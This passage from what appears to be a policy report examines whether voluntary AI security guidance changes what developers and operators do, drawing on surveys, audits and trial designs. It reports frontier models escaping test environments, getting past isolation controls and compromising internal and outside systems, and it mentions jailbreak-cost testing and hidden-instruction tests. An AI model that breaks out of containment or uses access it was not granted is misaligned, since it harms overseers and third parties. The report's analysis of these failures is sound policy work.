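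The agency is still involved, and signed the practices on control incidents less than two weeks after the task force's launch. But intelligence and defence officials are largely in charge of possible future rules. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, an under secretary from the Department of War is designing the process for reporting incidents, and the Pentagon is responsible for the framework under section 1513. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an NSA-led group also had the job of developing the voluntary scheme for early access to models.

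These officials know more than CISA does about foreign intelligence services, which is useful for writing rules on protecting model weights. They have less experience with questions such as whether a water company may let an AI agent adjust a pump. If the accord's measures become law, the first drafts will probably reflect what six very large developers and the national security agencies have already agreed.

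## Does the guidance change what developers and operators do?

The case for keeping guidance voluntary depends partly on whether companies follow it. Evidence could show any of four things. The parts maker's engineer may have heard of the NSA's 2024 sheet (awareness). The company may tell a customer that it follows the sheet (stated adoption). An outside assessor may confirm that the document assistant runs behind a firewall that allows only listed connections (verified adoption). Attackers may succeed less often than they would have without the guidance.

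None of these guarantees the next. MORSECORP, for example, had claimed far better security than its consultant found.

| What a study could show | Has anyone measured it for AI guidance? | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Yes, in Britain | 92% of 50 firms that sell AI security had heard of the British code |
| Stated adoption | Partly | Half of the same firms said they refer to the code |
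| Verified adoption | No public study is known | Outside tests and gradings of AI companies, which don't measure whether they follow the guidance |
| Fewer successful attacks | No public study is known | None |

Even verified adoption wouldn't prove that the guidance caused it. A company may have introduced multifactor login because its insurer asked.

### What businesses say

Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, has funded most of the direct evidence. Its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is close to a baseline because interviewers called businesses in January and February 2024, weeks after the agencies released their first guidelines. Of 239 businesses that already used AI, 40% said they had security practices specifically for it, 47% said they had none and 13% didn't know.

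Some of the 40% may have had few such practices in place. When interviewers asked businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them, 29% couldn't. The most common answer, given by 27%, was "firewalls for AI", a term too vague to identify a specific practice.

The interviewers called 10,924 businesses to get 350 interviews, and the businesses that took part were unusually careful about security. Of these, 29% said they followed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, compared with 5% in a larger survey of British businesses.

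DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a much better sample of 2,112 randomly chosen businesses, with results weighted to be nationally representative. Only 31% used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all British businesses) had practices to manage AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans.

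The earlier survey's 40% and the later survey's 24% aren't comparable, so they don't show a fall. The earlier figure covers only businesses that already used AI, from a sample that overrepresented large and careful ones. The later figure also includes businesses that were still considering AI. Neither survey connects the practices to any guidance document.

The breaches survey also asked about government security advice in general. When interviewers named several campaigns and codes, none of them about AI, 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of those, 38%, or about 22% of all businesses, said they had changed something as a result, and 46% said they had done nothing. But respondents may credit the government with changes they would have made anyway, and the survey counts a new virus scanner the same as a complete overhaul.

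Few businesses get their advice directly from the agencies. When asked where they had looked for information, 27% mentioned outside consultants or security providers unprompted, and 1% named the NCSC. If the guidance reaches ordinary operators at all, it probably does so mostly through the consultants and providers they hire.

### What the security firms say

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, of 50 firms that sell AI security services in Britain. Of these firms, 92% had heard of the British AI code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard that was developed from it. Before anyone mentioned the code, half of the firms named it among the documents they refer to when creating or selling services, and 58% named NCSC guidance.

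No other survey has comparable figures for AI guidance, but these probably overstate its reach. The firms volunteered to take part, and they sell the kinds of services the code recommends, so they have a commercial reason to know it. Only 16% said they refer to the code when dealing with clients.

The firms were less positive about the code's influence. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its expected effect on their products at 6.1 on average, and the most common score was 5. Even many of those that gave high scores said the code matched what they were already doing. DSIT describes the code's role for them as "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation".

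Some who gave low scores said that they already followed other frameworks, such as OWASP's, or that customers didn't ask for the measures. Others wanted more enforcement.

The ministry's 2024 consultation collected opinions about the draft code, but no evidence of adoption. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 45% of the 107 people and organisations who answered the question thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not and 23% didn't know. The government wrongly called the 45% a majority.

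The 80% overall support for the government's plan is a poor guide to what the industry thought, because a single consultation response from a trade association can represent hundreds of companies. techUK (2024), the technology trade association, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

### What outsiders have checked

Independent tests avoid the problem of companies reporting on themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a FAR.AI test that measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI could not reliably get this help from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

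The testers attacked the models, so this is stronger evidence than any survey. But it covers only a small part of what the agencies recommend. A model could refuse every dangerous request while its weights were stored on a badly protected server. The result shows how much safeguards can differ between companies with access to the same free advice. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use in their products, so a company with weak safeguards can't easily argue that better ones are impractical.

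The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader but relies more on judgement. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats. The index covers subjects such as transparency and governance, so a good grade is little evidence that a company's network is secure. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

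Evidence on government bodies is more limited. GAO based its November 2026 report on published research, interviews and a meeting of experts, and did not audit whether agencies follow the guidance. Its 16 policy options include better use of fundamental security practices, which suggests the experts saw room for improvement. South Korea's review of AI at about 290 public bodies is closer to an audit, but it can't show whether American or British guidance works.

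Citations in company policies would at least show that companies had read the guidance. The clearest example of borrowing so far is Google DeepMind's use of security levels from RAND, which isn't a government agency. Agencies may also influence companies without being cited. OpenAI says that talks with security experts in federal and state government informed its cybersecurity action plan. This doesn't show which measures, if any, the company adopted because of those talks.

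### The summer of 2026 as a test

The largest developers know about the guidance, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all contributed to the 2023 guidelines. They also had warning that their models were getting better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

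Models from several companies still escaped from their test environments the following summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributes the company's incidents to a misconfiguration that connected its tests to the internet while the models were told they were in a simulation. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

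Johnson reports that security experts found the companies' test environments lacked both technical controls designed for such environments and outside monitoring tools to stop models from using access they shouldn't have. The agencies had already published advice on much of this.

| Subject | Advice published before the summer | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | A firewall that allows only listed connections, and a separate zone for new models (April 2024) | Anthropic's tests had an internet connection; OpenAI's models got past their isolation |
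| Access | Least privilege for agents, with a check at every request (April 2026) | OpenAI's models reached internal research systems |
| Monitoring | Logs of inputs and outputs (April 2024); checks on agents' tool calls (April 2026) | Outside monitoring tools were missing, and companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors |

Anthropic seems not to have carried out old advice properly in this case. Before starting a test, an engineer could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment. This takes seconds and would probably have exposed the mistake.

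The OpenAI case is more worrying for anyone who relies on checklists, because an assessor who asked whether the company isolated its test models could fairly have answered yes. The controls existed but weren't strong enough for models with that much hacking skill and reduced safeguards. Only a serious attempt to break out, by people or by another model, could have shown this in advance. The agencies recommended such tests in October, after the incidents.

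Defenders of the companies can reply that the older guidance had a different purpose. The 2024 sheet was for organisations that run finished models built by others. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which led to the British code, explicitly covered risks to AI systems and left out security risks that stem from them. The April 2026 guidance on agents covered misbehaviour without an attacker, but companies had only had it for a few months.

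This defence is good on some points, because none of the earlier documents explained how to contain a skilled hacking agent whose developer had deliberately weakened its safeguards. But it does little to justify an open internet connection. A firewall works the same way in a laboratory as in an office, and the 2023 guidelines covered development as well as deployment, including the pipelines that researchers use.

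The summer's escapes show that knowing the guidance didn't ensure adequate isolation, even at companies with large security teams. The guidance may still have prevented other escapes, but nobody knows how many. The public cases are also a biased sample, because a company has to notice an escape before it can disclose one. A developer with no reported incidents may just have worse monitoring.

On 21 October OpenAI called on governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. After its recent serious incident, the company may sincerely have concluded that voluntary measures aren't enough, but it would also benefit from a rule that imposed the same costs on its competitors.

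### Do orders work better than advice?

Nobody has compared mandatory with voluntary AI security measures. The closest analogy from ordinary cyber security is BOD 22-01, a directive CISA issued in November 2021. CISA keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. The directive ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates, generally within two weeks for newer ones, while the list is only advice for everyone else.

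In 2024 Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, published a study of how more than a million organisations had responded to CISA's list of flaws. The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies, which are required to meet CISA's deadlines, met them considerably more often than organisations that are not.

This suggests that a short, specific list helps even when following it is voluntary, and that an order helps more. But CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, so many organisations would have fixed it quickly anyway. Federal agencies also get scans and technical help from CISA, which may explain part of their lead. And a listed flaw usually has a patch, whereas working out "appropriate restrictions" on an AI system could take weeks.

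In May 2024, 68 software makers signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, agreeing to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multifactor login and fewer default passwords. The pledge improves on most handbooks because its goals are few and fairly concrete. But each company chose how to show its progress and reported on itself, so the results are mostly evidence of what companies say they adopted. A company that already planned to remove its default passwords could also sign without extra work.

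### What Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme shows

Cyber Essentials falls between advice and an order. An organisation can earn a certificate by putting basic controls in place in five areas, including firewalls, access rights and software updates. Some British government contracts require that certificate.

In the breaches survey, 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas, but only 17% had heard of the scheme. Many had evidently come close to the recommended standard without reading the guidance, so their controls don't prove that it worked.

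The share of businesses that reported adhering to the standard rose from 3% to 5% in a year. Among large businesses, it rose from 21% to 35%, and the share that required their suppliers to be certified rose from 10% to 26% over the same period. The survey included only 155 large businesses, so their exact figures are uncertain, and it can't prove that one change caused the other.

Interviews with some participants support the connection. A small technology firm was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it. Another charity didn't find the standard very useful but was considering the stricter version for the same reason. DSIT also spoke to a manufacturer whose machines depend on old software that couldn't meet the requirements.

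There is some evidence that the controls themselves work. Jose Such and colleagues, then at Lancaster University, examined 200 internet-based vulnerabilities and found that the controls would fully or partly protect small companies against nearly all of them. The British government also cites insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with the controls in place. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, since companies that get certified are likely to be more careful in other ways too. The Lancaster study avoids this problem because it tested the controls directly, but it didn't measure whether real companies suffered fewer attacks.

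### Why people ignore security advice

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Following each recommendation takes the reader time every day, and the attack it prevents may never come. Herley calculated that if all US internet users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the lost time would cost far more than the fraud.

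The same reasoning applies to a small company. If each of the 39 main bullet points in the 2024 sheet took the parts maker's engineer three days, the whole list would take 117 working days, about half a year. During that time, the engineer would have to neglect much of the company's other security work.

In 2020 Elissa Redmiles and colleagues published a study of 374 pieces of security advice for ordinary internet users. Professionals considered 89% of them effective and placed 118 among the top five things a user should do. Readers had too much sound advice and little help from experts in setting priorities.

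Both studies concern individual computer users. A company can pay somebody to read a handbook, so the comparison is weaker for a frontier developer than for the parts maker. But small businesses described similar difficulties in DSIT's interviews. Some said government guidance was written for larger organisations and was hard to apply to their own systems. One owner wanted "a really simple" guide to what a small business needs to think about. Others warned that the government could publish so much advice that people stop listening. The amount the agencies published on AI in 2026 probably increased that risk.

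### What would make the guidance work better

This evidence favours a shorter, prioritised list. The agencies could put five measures for operators on the first page, say which to do first, and keep the rest as a reference. They could easily answer the objection that companies differ by adding a separate page for each common situation, such as using a hosted chatbot, running a downloaded model or giving an agent access to payments.

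An outsider should also be able to check each measure. "Block all outgoing connections except those on this list, and test the block before every run" is easier to check than advice to isolate the system. CISA's list of flaws, which includes dates, is also easier to check.

Pressure from large customers could probably change what developers and operators do more than another handbook would. Among the AI security firms in the market survey, 70% said that more demand from clients would encourage them to expand their services, and 51% said the same of legislation. These firms would profit from both, which may have influenced their answers, but the growth of Cyber Essentials among large businesses and their suppliers also suggests that customer demand is effective.

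Demand from ordinary buyers won't be enough. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 39% of businesses said they didn't expect AI companies to build any particular security features into their products, and another 33% weren't sure. Businesses can't ask for protections they have never thought about. Secure default settings matter more to them than advice because the defaults protect customers even if they don't read any guidance.

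The agencies should also write for consultants, whom many small businesses already listen to. Ready-made tests for a document assistant might reach the parts maker faster through the firm that maintains its network than through an NSA web page.

### How to measure the effect

A fair test would assign guidance at random. Researchers could recruit British or American companies that run AI assistants and divide them into three groups. One would carry on as usual, one would receive the existing handbook and a reminder to use it, and one would receive a short ranked list and an offer of help. The first group could still read the documents, which are public, but the reminders and help would still create a difference between the groups.

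After six months, assessors who didn't know which group a company was in would inspect its system. With permission, they could also place a document containing a harmless hidden instruction in the company's archive and see whether the assistant followed it. The researchers should count every company in its original group, even if it ignored the guidance, because otherwise they would be comparing diligent companies with everyone else.

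The number of companies needed depends on what the researchers measure. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

companies, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a given result in the two groups being compared. If guidance raised the share with AI security practices from 24% to 34%, about 320 companies per group would be enough. If it cut successful test attacks from 60% to 45%, the study would need about 170. But if the researchers waited for real breaches, and guidance cut the yearly rate from 4% to 2%, they would need about 1,140 per group. Test attacks are therefore a more practical measure, although they show only whether the defences work against the attacks that the testers thought of.

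Companies would still have to volunteer, and the volunteers would probably care more about security than the average company. Random assignment would make the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could be smaller on companies that care less. A government could reduce this problem by running the study among its own suppliers and making participation a condition of the contract.

There are too few frontier developers for an experiment of this kind. An outside team could instead inspect all of them on the same measures at regular intervals, starting before the next round of guidance comes out. The team shouldn't rely on the number of incidents, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them. A better measure would be how long a company takes to notice a forbidden connection that the team secretly opens in a test network, with a harmless program inside in place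 of a real agent. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026 could do this, if the companies let them use a common test and publish the results.
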